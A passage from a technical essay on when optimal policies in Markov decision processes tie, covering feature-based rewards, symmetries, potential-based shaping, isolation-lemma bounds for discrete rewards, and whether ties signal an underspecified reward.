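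A discount rate drawn from a continuous distribution has zero probability of being an irregular point. Ties can still occur with positive probability, because several policies can be optimal throughout an interval of discount rates.

### Accidental and structural ties

The delivery robot has a tie of this more persistent kind. Both its corridors are worth $\gamma$, whatever the discount rate.

| Discount rate | 1 now | 2 one step later | North corridor | South corridor |
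|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A tie is structural if it holds for every problem in the family under discussion, and accidental if it holds only at special values. When the discount rate varies, the tie between the corridors is structural, and the tie between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 later is accidental.

Two policies have equal value at every discount rate only if they have the same expected reward at every step. This is because a policy's value is a power series in $\gamma$ whose coefficients are the expected rewards at each step, and two such series agree at all discount rates only if all their coefficients agree. A lemma proved by Feinberg and He implies that if two deterministic policies have the same expected rewards from every state for the first $n$ steps, where $n$ is the number of states,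 they have the same expected rewards forever. The robot has four states, so checking four steps is enough.

Two policies can also have equal values at every discount rate but be optimal only at some rates. If the robot could earn 0.5 by stopping at the depot, then at $\gamma = 0.4$ stopping would be the only optimal action, although the corridors would still have equal values. Above $\gamma = 0.5$, only the corridors would be optimal, and at exactly 0.5 stopping would tie with them.

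Whether a tie is structural also depends on what varies. The sticking door breaks the tie between the corridors, so that tie is accidental when the transition probabilities vary. In the three-state example from Turner's dissertation, the two policies have equal value from the first state for every reward on states when $\gamma = 1/2$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, however, the policy that ends in the third state makes 0.9 discounted visits to the second state and 8.1 to the third, while the other policy has these numbers reversed. The tie at $\gamma = 1/2$ is therefore structural when the state rewards vary and accidental when the discount rate varies.

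### Average rewards and two-player games

Some problems use the long-run average reward per step instead of a discounted sum. This creates additional ties because a finite delay doesn't affect the average. Suppose one policy takes the agent directly to a room that gives a reward of 1 per step, while another first takes it through five corridors that give no reward. Both policies average 1, although at a discount rate of 0.9 their discounted returns are 10 and 5.9. Their averages would still be equal if the rewards changed, since both policies end in the same room.

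This cannot happen if every transition is possible, because the agent then keeps returning to every state and no choice affects only the beginning. Harwood and colleagues use such environments to prove that the policy with the highest average reward is also almost always unique when the transition probabilities vary.

In *Logarithmic regret of exploration in average reward Markov decision processes*, Boone and Gaujal (2025) vary the rewards in environments where the agent can get from any state to any other. They avoid ties caused by delays by counting temporary gains and losses as well as the long-run average. Adding independent, normally distributed noise to the reward of every state-action pair leaves exactly one best action in each state by this criterion, with probability 1. The proof again uses hyperplanes. They also show that the best actions are unique exactly when sufficiently small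 changes to the rewards leave the set of best actions unchanged.

Accidental ties can still be a problem for an agent that has to learn the rewards. Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, give an example in which one policy has an average reward of 2 and the other has an average reward of $2 + \theta$, where $\theta$ is unknown. At $\theta = 0$ the averages tie, and the first policy is better because of its immediate reward. But no finite amount of noisy data can establish that $\theta$ is exactly zero, so the agent can never be confident that the first policy is best. More generally, they prove that a learner can stop after a finite time with a chosen level of confidence in its answer only if a single policy is best by the finer criterion.

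Another uniqueness result applies to games in which two players take turns moving along the edges of a graph, one trying to maximise the total reward and the other to minimise it. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* adds independent, continuous noise to the reward of each move. At any fixed discount rate, the pair of optimal strategies is then unique with probability 1.

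The proof considers one move at a time. Suppose two moves from the same position are both optimal. Removing the first doesn't change the value of any position, because the player can use the second instead. The values can therefore be computed without the first move's reward, $x$, and the first move is worth $x$ plus a fixed number. Only one value of $x$ makes the two moves equally good, and continuous noise produces that value with probability zero.

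The paper also gives an upper bound on the probability of near-ties as the discount rate approaches 1. For any move between two positions with the same long-run average, the probability that the move is worse than the best one by a nonzero amount less than $\delta$ is at most $2\delta\phi$, where $\phi$ is the maximum density of the noise. Uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1 has density 5, so the probability of a nonzero gap smaller than 0.001 is at most 1%.

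A one-player game is a deterministic MDP, so the result covers gridworlds and other environments on the boundary of the space that Harwood and colleagues study, provided that each move's reward varies independently.

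## Which structured rewards produce ties anyway?

Designers rarely set the reward of every move independently. More often they choose a few features, such as parcels delivered or metres driven, and give each one a weight. The reward is then

$$R(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s,a) = w_1\phi_1(s,a) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s,a),$$

where the vector $\phi(s,a)$ lists the features of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Only the $k$ weights vary. If there are fewer weights than state-action pairs, these rewards have zero volume among all rewards, so the uniqueness theorem doesn't rule out ties in every one of them.

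### Policies tie when their feature totals agree

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train an agent from demonstrations without knowing the weights. To do this they add up each feature over time, with the usual discounting:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The value of a policy is $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, so a policy's feature totals are all we need to know about it. Two policies have equal value from a given start exactly when

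$$w \cdot \big(\mu(\pi) - \mu(\pi')\big) = 0,$$

which means that the weight vector is perpendicular to the difference between their totals.

If the totals differ, the weights that satisfy this equation form a hyperplane, which again has zero volume. If the totals are the same, the equation is $0 = 0$ and the policies have equal value for every choice of weights, though they may be optimal for only some of those choices.

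For the delivery robot, let the first feature count deliveries and the second count broken vases. Going north has totals $(0.9, 0)$ and going south has totals $(0.9, 0.9)$. The routes therefore tie only if the vase weight is zero, so the tie is accidental in this two-feature family. If the designer uses only the delivery feature, both routes total 0.9 and tie for every delivery weight, so the same tie is structural in the one-feature family.

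Turner and colleagues' corollary for finite sets of vectors also applies to feature totals, so for almost every weight vector, all policies that are optimal from a given start have the same totals. The optimal policy is unique exactly when only one policy produces those totals. With a separate feature for each state-action pair, the totals are the visit distribution, and the optimal policy is unique for almost every weight vector. With fewer features, the optimal policy may still be unique, or there may be ties for every weight vector.

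### Features that ignore a difference

Abbeel and Ng test their method on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 blocks of 16 by 16. Each feature marks one block, so 64 weights determine the rewards of all 16,384 cells. If moves always succeeded, an agent in the block with the highest weight could move anywhere inside it without losing reward. In the 196 cells that are not on the block's edge, all four moves would tie as optimal.

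In their experiment, however, moves fail 30% of the time and send the agent in a random direction. A failed move near the edge of the best block can carry the agent out of it, so cells there are worth less than cells further in, and moving towards the edge is no longer as good as moving away from it. Coarse features therefore produce a tie only if the environment also allows two behaviours with the same totals.

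A designer who can reward every state-action pair separately can break any tie by adding a small bonus to each action of one optimal policy, as *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (2026) shows. A designer with only one weight per block can't add this bonus, because changing a weight changes the reward for every action in the block.

### Redundant actions

Doors 2 and 3 in the building lead to the same room, so features of states can't distinguish them. Gridworlds often have similar redundancy at their walls. If an agent that moves into a wall stays where it is, two moves leave it in place in a corner. If the agent receives a reward for every step it spends in that corner and none elsewhere, both moves are optimal for every positive weight.

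In some models, comparing features at a single step is enough to identify a tie. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) uses linear MDPs, in which the features determine both the reward and the transition probabilities. Two actions with the same features in a state therefore have equal value for every weight vector. In other environments, actions with the same features now may lead to different features later. For example, the robot's first step has the same features whichever corridor it enters, because it has not yet delivered or broken anything.

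### Symmetries

*Symmetry Learning for Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a grid that is symmetric about its vertical axis, so going east from cell (2,1) is equivalent to going west from cell (4,1). When a reflection leaves the transition probabilities and rewards unchanged, equivalent state-action pairs have the same $Q^*$, which *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (2020) calls optimal value equivalence.

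These two pairs belong to different cells, so their equality is not a tie. But the reflection maps each cell in the middle column to itself and swaps east with west, so going east and going west from (3,1) must have equal values. They tie if one of them is optimal, for example if there is a reward of 1 at each end of the row. If the only reward were further up the middle column, going north would be better than either.

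Symmetry in the environment produces ties only if the reward has the same symmetry. Suppose the two ends of the row have separate features, each with its own weight. Each end is two steps away, so going west has feature totals $(0.9, 0)$ and going east has $(0, 0.9)$. The two routes tie only if the weights are equal. If a single feature covers reaching either end, they tie for every weight.

A more general tool is the MDP homomorphism, which maps an MDP to a smaller one by merging state-action pairs. *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires merged pairs to have the same reward and the same probability of reaching each merged group of states. The pairs need not be mirror images of each other. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) explains that an optimal policy for the smaller MDP can be lifted to an optimal policy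 for the original. If two actions in a state merge into one, the lifted policy can divide the merged action's probability between them in any way. The smaller MDP can then have a single optimal policy while the original has infinitely many.

### A single reward at the goal

An agent moves on a five-by-five grid with the goal in the bottom right corner. It can move to any adjacent cell, and moves always succeed. Reaching the goal ends the task and gives a reward of 1, which is the only reward.

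From a cell $d$ steps away from the goal, the best possible value is $\gamma^{d-1}$. An optimal agent must reduce its distance at every step, and it doesn't matter how. The opposite corner is eight steps away, so its value at $\gamma = 0.9$ is $0.9^7$, or about 0.478. Every shortest path from there consists of four moves right and four moves down in some order, which gives

$$\binom{8}{4} = 70$$

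paths. In the 16 cells outside the goal's row and column, both right and down reduce the distance, so they tie. The other eight cells have one optimal move each. The number of deterministic optimal policies is therefore $2^{16} = 65{,}536$.

An agent that tosses a fair coin whenever two moves tie doesn't take all the tied paths with equal probability. It goes right along the top edge and then down with probability 1/16, because it makes only four tosses before it reaches the goal's column. A path that alternates between right and down takes seven tosses and has probability 1/128.

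A homomorphism explains all 16 ties. It merges all the cells at the same distance from the goal, and all the moves that reduce that distance. This turns the grid into a line of nine positions, where the agent can step closer to the goal or further away. Stepping closer is the only optimal policy on the line, but 16 cells of the grid have two moves that bring the agent closer. Reflection across the diagonal through the goal explains only the four ties in cells on the diagonal.

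The family of goal rewards has only one weight, and changing it never gives a unique optimal policy. Every positive weight makes the same 65,536 policies optimal. With a negative weight, the agent should avoid the goal forever, which it can do in many ways. With a weight of zero, every policy is optimal.

Ties among some policies can force ties with others, a counterpart to the product structure of optimal policies. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* finds that, in a two-state environment with four deterministic policies, any reward that gives three of them equal value must give the fourth the same value.

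### Step costs and shaping leave these ties in place

Adding a penalty of 0.01 per step to the goal reward leaves the 70 shortest paths from the far corner tied, because each has eight steps. The discounted penalty on each path is $0.01 \times (1-0.9^8)/0.1$, or about 0.057, which lowers the path's value from 0.478 to 0.421.

Another common change is to reward progress. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, study additions of the form

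$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where the potential $\Phi$ gives each state a number. This is potential-based shaping. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a short proof that it preserves the optimal policies. When we add up the shaping rewards along a path, with discounting, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. After $T$ steps only $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$ remains. The first term shrinks to zero as $T$ grows, provided that the potential is bounded, and the second doesn't depend on the policy.

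Every action value in a state therefore falls by the state's potential, $\Phi(s)$. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the equation $Q^*_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. Because the change is the same for every action, ties remain and action gaps keep their size. If the task ends at a goal, the goal's potential must be zero. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) includes this condition in its definition.

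For example, the cell immediately right of the far corner could have a potential of 1 and every other cell a potential of 0. Moving right from the corner then earns 0.9, while moving down earns nothing. But leaving that cell on the next step gives a reward of −1, which is worth −0.9 from the corner, so both moves still have a value of 0.478.

Reflection across the diagonal no longer preserves the immediate rewards, but the ties on the diagonal remain. *Hidden Symmetries and Model Reduction in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) calls such a symmetry hidden because it is visible only in another MDP with the same transitions and optimal policies. Comparing two actions' immediate rewards is therefore a poor test for a tie.

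Bonuses that aren't derived from a potential function can change the optimal policy, and Ng and colleagues trace some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to them. Suppose every move towards the goal earns a bonus of 0.5 and moving away costs nothing. An agent next to the goal gets 1.5 for finishing but about 2.37 for stepping away and back forever.

A potential can also reward a round trip, but the agent gains nothing by taking it. If $\Phi$ is minus the distance to the goal, an agent four steps away that steps back and returns collects 0.76 in shaping reward. The remaining shaping rewards are then worth $0.81 \times 4 = 3.24$, for a total of 4, the same as if it had gone straight to the goal.

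Ng and colleagues also show that, apart from rescaling the reward, pot
-based additions are the only ones that are safe in every environment. The uniform step penalty is not potential-based here, because it stops at the goal. It preserves the ties because the tied paths are equally long. A reward of 0.2 per step would make wandering forever, with a value of 2, better than walking to the goal from the far corner, with a value of 1.62.

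Shaping can still affect which of the tied policies an agent learns. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) shows that shaping has the same effect on a learner as starting its value estimates at $\Phi(s)$. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* notes that this equivalence may fail for other learning rules or for nonlinear function approximation, including neural networks.

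*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that when potentials depend on the action, the learner must remove them from its final action values to be sure of keeping the optimal policies. Otherwise, two tied actions with different potentials would appear to have different values.

Skalse and colleagues also give a condition for a new reward $R'$ to have exactly the same optimal actions as the old one. There must be a function $\Psi$ on states such that

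$$R'(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\Psi(s') \le \Psi(s),$$

with equality for the old optimal actions and no others. The function $\Psi$ is then the optimal value under $R'$.

We can use this condition to count the dimensions of the set of rewards that preserve all 16 ties. The grid has 78 possible moves, 40 towards the goal and 38 away from it. If we choose $\Psi$ for the 24 cells other than the goal, the equalities fix the rewards of the 40 moves towards the goal. The other 38 rewards only have to be low enough. Infinitely many choices of rewards therefore preserve the ties, and they fill a region with $24 + 38 = 62$ dimensions inside a 78-dimensional space, since each of the 16 ties removes one dimension.

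### Independent noise breaks the ties

We can give each of the 78 moves its own cost by adding an independent draw from a continuous distribution to the uniform cost of 0.01. Each move is then a separate feature, so with probability 1 only one optimal policy remains, as for other rewards on state-action pairs.

The resulting action gap can be very small. Suppose that, from the cell diagonally next to the goal, going right and then down costs 0.0103 and 0.0098, while going down and then right costs 0.0101 and 0.0102. The two routes are then worth 0.88088 and 0.88072, a near-tie with a gap of 0.00016. The noise, rather than any preference of the designer's, has selected one policy out of 65,536.

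The noise must differ between moves to break the ties. One random cost applied to every move would leave all 16 ties in place, as with the single random reward shared by two rooms. Even independent costs can leave ties if they take only a few values, because two routes can then have the same total cost with positive probability.

### Telling a structural tie from an accidental one

We can tell which kind of tie a reward has by comparing the feature totals of the tied policies. The table compares these totals for three routes from the far corner of the grid, using one feature for reaching the goal and another for each step taken.

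| Route | Goal total | Step total | Value with goal 1, step −0.01 | Value with goal 0.9, step 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 steps, along the edges | 0.478 | 5.695 | 0.421 | 1 |
| 8 steps, alternating right and down | 0.478 | 5.695 | 0.421 | 1 |
| 10 steps, with a detour | 0.387 | 6.513 | 0.322 | 1 |

The first two routes have the same totals, so they tie whatever the weights, and the designer would need another feature to separate them. The detour has different totals and ties with the other routes only when the goal's weight is nine times the step's weight. In the last column, the final step gives a total reward of 1, which equals the discounted return from receiving 0.1 per step forever, so the agent's return is the same whenever it arrives, or if it never does. A slight change to either weight breaks this tie.

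To compare two actions in the same state, we need the totals that follow each of them:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\Big].$$

These are the successor features of the action, and *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) notes that they let us evaluate a policy immediately for any weights. *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (2025) observes that successor features are action values with features in place of rewards. An ordinary policy evaluation method can therefore compute them one feature at a time.

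Suppose two actions tie, and we follow the same optimal policy $\pi$ after either one. If their successor features are equal, the actions have equal value under $\pi$ for all weights, although they are optimal only for weights that keep $\pi$ optimal. If their successor features differ, there is an accidental tie somewhere along the two routes, though not necessarily at the first step. For example, the two actions might lead to mirror-image rooms that each contain the same accidental tie. If $\pi$ breaks that tie differently in each room, the successor features differ even though the rooms are interchangeable. Repeating the comparison with other optimal policies will reveal that the difference comes from the tie inside the rooms.

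When the transition probabilities are unknown, we must estimate the totals from sampled runs, as Abbeel and Ng do for their demonstrations. With features between 0 and 1 and a discount rate of 0.9, stopping each run after 66 steps changes a total by less than 0.01. Abbeel and Ng also show that if two policies' totals are within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other, their values differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every weight vector of length 1 or less. Close estimates are therefore evidence that the policies at least nearly tie across the whole family of rewards. But because of sampling error, we can't confirm that two totals are exactly equal, so proving that a tie is structural requires an exact calculation or an argument from the environment's structure.

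## How common are ties when rewards take finitely many values?

The uniqueness theorem allows rewards to be any real number, but designers usually choose from a short list, such as 0 and 1 or the whole numbers from −10 to 10. If each state-action pair can have one of $W$ reward levels, there are $W^{|S||A|}$ possible reward functions. This set is finite, so it has zero volume, and the theorem allows ties on any set of zero volume. Every one of these reward functions could therefore have a tie without contradicting the theorem.

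Consider the building again, where door 1 leads from the hall to room 1, doors 2 and 3 lead to room 2, and the agent can stay in room 1 or cross to room 2. It has six state-action pairs, so if each reward is 0 or 1, there are $2^6 = 64$ reward functions. At a discount rate of 0.9, 30 of them have a tie. In 16 of these, all the rewards inside the two rooms are equal, so staying and crossing tie. In the other 14, only doors tie. To say how common ties are when rewards take finitely many values, we have to count the reward functions or assign them probabilities.

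### A single choice among several actions

Suppose an agent chooses once among three actions, and each action independently has a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. There are eight equally likely reward assignments, and in three of them exactly one action earns 1. The best action is therefore unique with probability 3/8, and the probability of a tie is 5/8.

The same count works for $k$ actions and $W$ levels. A particular action is the only best one if its reward is at some level and the other $k-1$ rewards are all lower. If there are $i$ lower levels, this has probability $(1/W)(i/W)^{k-1}$. Adding over the levels and the actions gives

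$$\Pr(\text{tie}) = 1 - \frac{k}{W^k}\sum_{i=0}^{W-1} i^{k-1}.$$

For three actions this simplifies to $(3W-1)/(2W^2)$.

| Reward levels | 2 actions | 3 actions | 10 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 62.5% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 10% | 14.5% | 42.6% |
| 100 | 1% | 1.5% | 4.9% |

The chance of a tie is close to $k/(2W)$ when there are many more levels than actions. If actions far outnumber levels, a tie is almost certain and usually involves several actions. With 100 actions and ten levels, about ten actions share the top reward. *Approximations for the number of maxima and near-maxima in independent data* (2025) bounds the error in approximating the number of draws that equal the maximum and the number that fall within a chosen distance of it.

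### The isolation lemma

In an MDP the agent makes many choices and its rewards add up, so counting ties directly soon becomes impractical. The isolation lemma, which Mulmuley, Vazirani and Vazirani published in 1987, avoids the count. If each of $n$ elements has a weight drawn independently and uniformly from the whole numbers 1 to $T$, and a set's weight is the sum of its elements' weights, then in any family of sets the lightest set is unique with probability at least $1 - n/T$.

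The bound depends on the number of elements but not on the number of sets. Twenty elements have 184,756 subsets of size ten. If the weights go up to 1,000, there are fewer than 10,000 possible totals, so on average more than 18 of these subsets share each total. Even so, the lightest subset is unique with probability at least 98%.

The proof uses a threshold for each element. Rao (2011), in *Isolation Lemma and Polynomial Based Constructions*, defines it for a family $\mathcal{F}$ and weights $w$ as

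$$\alpha(x) = \min_{S \in \mathcal{F},\, x \notin S} w(S) - \min_{S \in \mathcal{F},\, x \in S} \big(w(S) - w(x)\big).$$

The threshold for an element $x$ is the weight at which the lightest set containing $x$ would weigh the same as the lightest set without it. The weight of $x$ cancels, so the threshold depends only on the weights of the other elements. If two sets tie for lightest, some element belongs to one and not the other, and its weight must equal its threshold. This has probability at most $1/T$ for each element, so summing over the $n$ elements shows that a tie has probability at most $n/T$.

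### A version for decision processes

We can derive a bound for MDPs in the same way, with policies in place of sets. Choose a state $s$ and an action $a$, and fix every reward except $r(s,a)$. The best value from $s$ among policies that never take $a$ there does not depend on $r(s,a)$. A policy that takes $a$ in $s$ does so immediately when started from $s$, so raising $r(s,a)$ by 1 raises its value from $s$ by at least 1. The best value among these policies therefore strictly increases with $r(s,a)$, so it equals the best value without $a$ for at most one value of $r(s,a)$, the threshold for $(s,a)$.

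If $a$ ties with another action in $s$, there is an optimal policy that uses $a$ there and another that doesn't. The two best values are then equal, and $r(s,a)$ must be at its threshold. Now suppose that all the rewards are independent and uniform on $W$ levels. The threshold depends only on the other rewards, so $r(s,a)$ equals it with probability at most $1/W$. Adding over all the state-action pairs gives

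$$\Pr(\text{some state has a tie}) \le \frac{|S||A|}{W}.$$

A reward with continuous noise, as in *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games*, almost never lands exactly on a threshold where policies tie. If the reward can take only $W$ values, the probability of a tie can be as high as $1/W$.

It can also be zero, because the threshold may fall between two levels. Suppose every action in room 1 earns 0.3, staying in room 2 earns 0.5, and doors 2 and 3 earn 0. Doors 2 and 3 are then worth 4.5, while door 1 is worth 4.32 plus its own reward, so its threshold is 0.18. If rewards must be multiples of 0.1, door 1 can't tie with the other two.

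A tie puts at least two actions at their thresholds, and the expected number of actions at their thresholds is at most $|S||A|/W$. The probability that two or more actions are at their thresholds is at most half this expectation, so the bound falls to $|S||A|/(2W)$. For a single choice among three actions with ten reward levels, this gives 15%, close to the exact 14.5%.

The other improvement helps when there are few levels. Ta-Shma (2015), in *A simple proof of the Isolation Lemma*, proves that the lightest set is unique with probability at least $(1 - 1/T)^n$, which is positive even if there are more elements than weights. The proof also adapts to MDPs if the levels are equally spaced. If we take any reward function that doesn't use the top level, choose one of its optimal policies, and raise the reward for that policy's action in every state by one level, the chosen policy gains one level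 at every step. Any other policy gains less from a state where it acts differently, because its first action there earns no increase. The chosen policy is therefore the only optimal one.

This step is reversible because the new reward function determines the policy, and lowering the rewards for the policy's actions recovers the starting function. Different starting functions therefore lead to different new ones. There are $(W-1)^{|S||A|}$ starting functions, so a share of at least $(1-1/W)^{|S||A|}$ of all reward functions has a single optimal policy.

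### One hundred states and four actions

An environment with 100 states and four actions in each has 400 state-action pairs. The table gives each upper bound on the chance of a tie, with a dash where the bound is 100% or more.

| Reward levels $W$ | $400/W$ | $200/W$ | $1 - (1-1/W)^{400}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | – | just under 100% |
| 100 | – | – | 98.2% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 20% | 33% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.04% | 0.02% | 0.04% |

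With two levels, the bounds are almost uninformative, and the probability of a tie depends heavily on the environment. If the agent's actions don't affect which state comes next, for example, each state is a separate choice among four actions, and the best action is unique with probability $4/16 = 1/4$. All 100 states have a unique best action with probability $(1/4)^{100}$, so a tie in at least one state is practically certain.

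Suppose instead that we draw all the transition probabilities at random from a continuous distribution. If an optimal policy uses action $a$ in some state, the policy's values don't depend on where another action $b$ would lead from that state, so $b$ ties with $a$ only if the expected value of the next state after $b$ equals one exact number. Randomly drawn transition probabilities almost never produce that number unless all states have the same value.

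With zero-one rewards, if every state has at least one action that earns 1, the agent can collect 1 at every step from anywhere, so all states have the same value. This happens with probability $(15/16)^{100}$, or about 0.16%, and some state will then almost certainly have two such actions, which tie. All states also have the same value if every reward is zero, but that is far rarer. The chance of a tie is therefore about 0.16%, even though the rewards take only two values.

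### More levels do not remove near-ties

A non-optimal action's $Q^*$ is lower than that of the best action in the same state by exactly the difference between its threshold and its reward. If the $W$ levels are equally spaced between 0 and 1, the probability that some state has an action gap below $\varepsilon$ is therefore at most $|S||A|(\varepsilon + 1/W)$. With 400 pairs, a million levels and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, this bound is about 4%, a hundred times the 0.04% bound for exact ties. Increasing $W$ further would hardly reduce the 4% bound.

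Rounding continuous rewards to finitely many levels is unlikely to change the best behaviour if the rounding is fine enough and the problem has many states. Loff and Skomra (2024) show this in *Smoothed analysis of deterministic discounted and mean-payoff games* for deterministic problems where one agent optimises a long-run average and can reach any cycle from any start. Suppose there are $n$ states and $m$ moves, and the rewards are independent with densities of at most $\phi$. Then, with probability at least $1 - 1/n$, the best cycle is unique and remains so even if every reward changes by up to $1/(3n^2m\phi)$.

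For 100 states, 400 moves and rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, changing each reward by up to about $8.3 \times 10^{-8}$ preserves the best cycle with probability at least 99%. Rounding to seven decimal places stays within this limit, since it changes each reward by at most $5 \times 10^{-8}$. The agent may still have several optimal policies, because any route into that cycle gives the same long-run average reward.

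Results of this kind don't automatically extend to two players. Loff and Skomra report that Boros and colleagues claimed a similar result for two-player games in 2011 and later retracted it. In one of Loff and Skomra's examples, changing the reward of a single move makes that move enter and leave the players' optimal cycle exponentially many times.

### Designed rewards break the assumptions

The count for MDPs assumes that the rewards are independent and uniform. Uniformity is easier to relax, because we can replace $1/W$ with the probability of the most likely level. But in most designed rewards that level is zero, and its probability is high. Suppose each reward is zero with probability 0.9 and otherwise comes from a million positive levels. For 400 state-action pairs, the bound is then $400 \times 0.9 = 360$, which is uninformative. In a single choice among three actions, all three rewards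 are zero with probability $0.9^3$, so the chance of a tie is about 73% despite the million levels.

The five-by-five grid with a single reward at the goal is an extreme case. Only two of its 78 moves reach the goal, so the other 76 rewards are zero. Setting each reward by a fair coin toss would produce this function about once in $3 \times 10^{23}$ attempts. But it is one of the first a designer would write, and its single goal makes ties certain. Pass-or-fail rewards for language models also have only two levels, and designers do not choose between them at random.

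Independence fails whenever several actions share a reward. Suppose we draw a reward for each state of the building, independently and uniformly from $W$ levels, and give it to every action in that state. Raising the reward in the hall now raises the value of all three doors equally, so no single door has a threshold. Doors 2 and 3 tie for best unless room 1 has a higher reward than room 2, which gives a tie with probability

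$$\frac{W+1}{2W}.$$

The chance of a tie is 75% with two reward levels and still just over 50% with a million. If each of the six state-action pairs had its own independent reward, the chance with a million levels would be at most 0.0006%.

A designer can satisfy the assumptions by adding a small random penalty to each move. In the five-by-five grid, drawing each penalty independently and uniformly from 7,800 levels makes the probability of a tie at most $78/7{,}800$, or 1%. Penalties between 0 and 0.001 are too small to make a detour worthwhile, so any policy that remains optimal still follows shortest paths.

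## Does a tie show that the reward is underspecified?

Random penalties remove ties but contain no information about what the designer wants, so the absence of a tie can't show that a reward is complete. To see what the presence of a tie shows, we can compare the delivery robot's proxy reward with the intended reward in three versions of the building. In all three, the proxy reward is 1 for the delivery and 0 for everything else.

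### Three versions of the delivery robot

In the first version, the two corridors are equally long, and the vase in the south corridor is an heirloom that the designer forgot to mention. The robot breaks the vase on its second step, and the penalty of about 0.56 at that step lowers the intended value, measured from the depot, by 0.5. Both routes are worth 0.9 under the proxy reward, but under the intended reward north is worth 0.9 and south only 0.4.

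In the second version, the north route is one step longer, so south is the only optimal choice under the proxy reward, at 0.9 against 0.81 for north. Under the intended reward, south is worth 0.4 and north 0.81, so the only policy that is optimal under the proxy takes the wrong route.

In the third version, the corridors are equally long, there is no vase, and the designer doesn't mind which way the robot goes. The routes tie at 0.9 under both rewards.

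| Version | Proxy value, north and south | Intended value, north and south | Tie under the proxy? | Anything missing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Equal routes, forgotten vase | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.4 | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Shorter route past the vase | 0.81, 0.9 | 0.81, 0.4 | No | Yes |
| 3. Equal routes, no vase | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.9 | Yes | No |

A reward can be underspecified without a tie, as in the second version, and it can have a tie without being underspecified, as in the third.

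Varying the penalty $c$ that the reward gives for breaking the vase shows why. In the first version, the routes tie only at $c = 0$, which is equivalent to leaving the vase out of the reward. In the second version, they tie at $c = 0.09$, because the south route's return is 0.09 higher before the penalty. Leaving the vase out therefore produces a tie only if the two routes' returns are otherwise equal. If a designer remembered the vase but set the penalty at 0.05, the robot would still break it in the second version.

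### The uniqueness theorem gives no likelihood ratio

A tie could still be evidence of an omission without proving one. Let $T$ stand for a tie, $U$ for an underspecified reward and $C$ for a complete one. Bayes' rule says that

$$\frac{\Pr(U \mid T)}{\Pr(C \mid T)} = \frac{\Pr(U)}{\Pr(C)} \times \frac{\Pr(T \mid U)}{\Pr(T \mid C)}.$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If it is above 1, a tie makes an omission more likely.

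The uniqueness theorem doesn't depend on whether the reward is complete. If complete and underspecified rewards on state-action pairs both come from continuous joint distributions, even very different ones, a tie has probability zero under both. The likelihood ratio for a tie is then 0/0, which is undefined, so the rarity of ties alone doesn't favour either explanation.

To get a ratio, we have to make different assumptions about complete and underspecified rewards. For example, we could suppose that the penalty for breaking the vase is drawn from a continuum in complete rewards, and is exactly zero in underspecified ones because the designer forgot it. In a building with equal corridors, complete rewards then never produce a tie and underspecified ones always do, so a tie proves that the designer forgot the vase. But this assumes that every designer cares about the vase at least a little,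 since zero is the correct penalty for a designer who doesn't.

A tie is weak evidence that the designer left something out of the reward. Suppose 100 designers each write a reward for a building with equal corridors and an object in one of them. Fifty care about the object, but 10 of those forget to include it in the reward. Those 10 have a tie, as do the 50 who don't care, so about 17% of the ties (10 of 60) come from omissions. Before anyone looks for ties, the chance of an omission is 10%, so the tie has a likelihood ratio of 1.8.

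| Designers who care about the object | Chance of an omission | Chance of an omission, given a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 10% | 17% |
| 90% | 18% | 64% |
| 100% | 20% | 100% |

The ratio can also fall below 1. Booth, Knox and colleagues observe in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that a reward that exactly matches the true measure of success is often sparse, such as 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Such rewards are hard to learn from, so designers often replace them. Sparse rewards tend to produce ties, as the grid with a single goal shows, while a reward with many extra terms may have none.

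In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) give examples of those extra terms. They reviewed 19 publications that train driving agents and judged that 13 added rewards for how to drive, such as staying near the centre of the lane, avoiding lane changes or steering straight. Such a term can break a tie between two routes even if the reward still omits something important. If, hypothetically, 80% of complete rewards had ties but only 40% of underspecified ones did, the ratio would be 0.5, and a tie would lower the probability of an omission from one in two to one in three.

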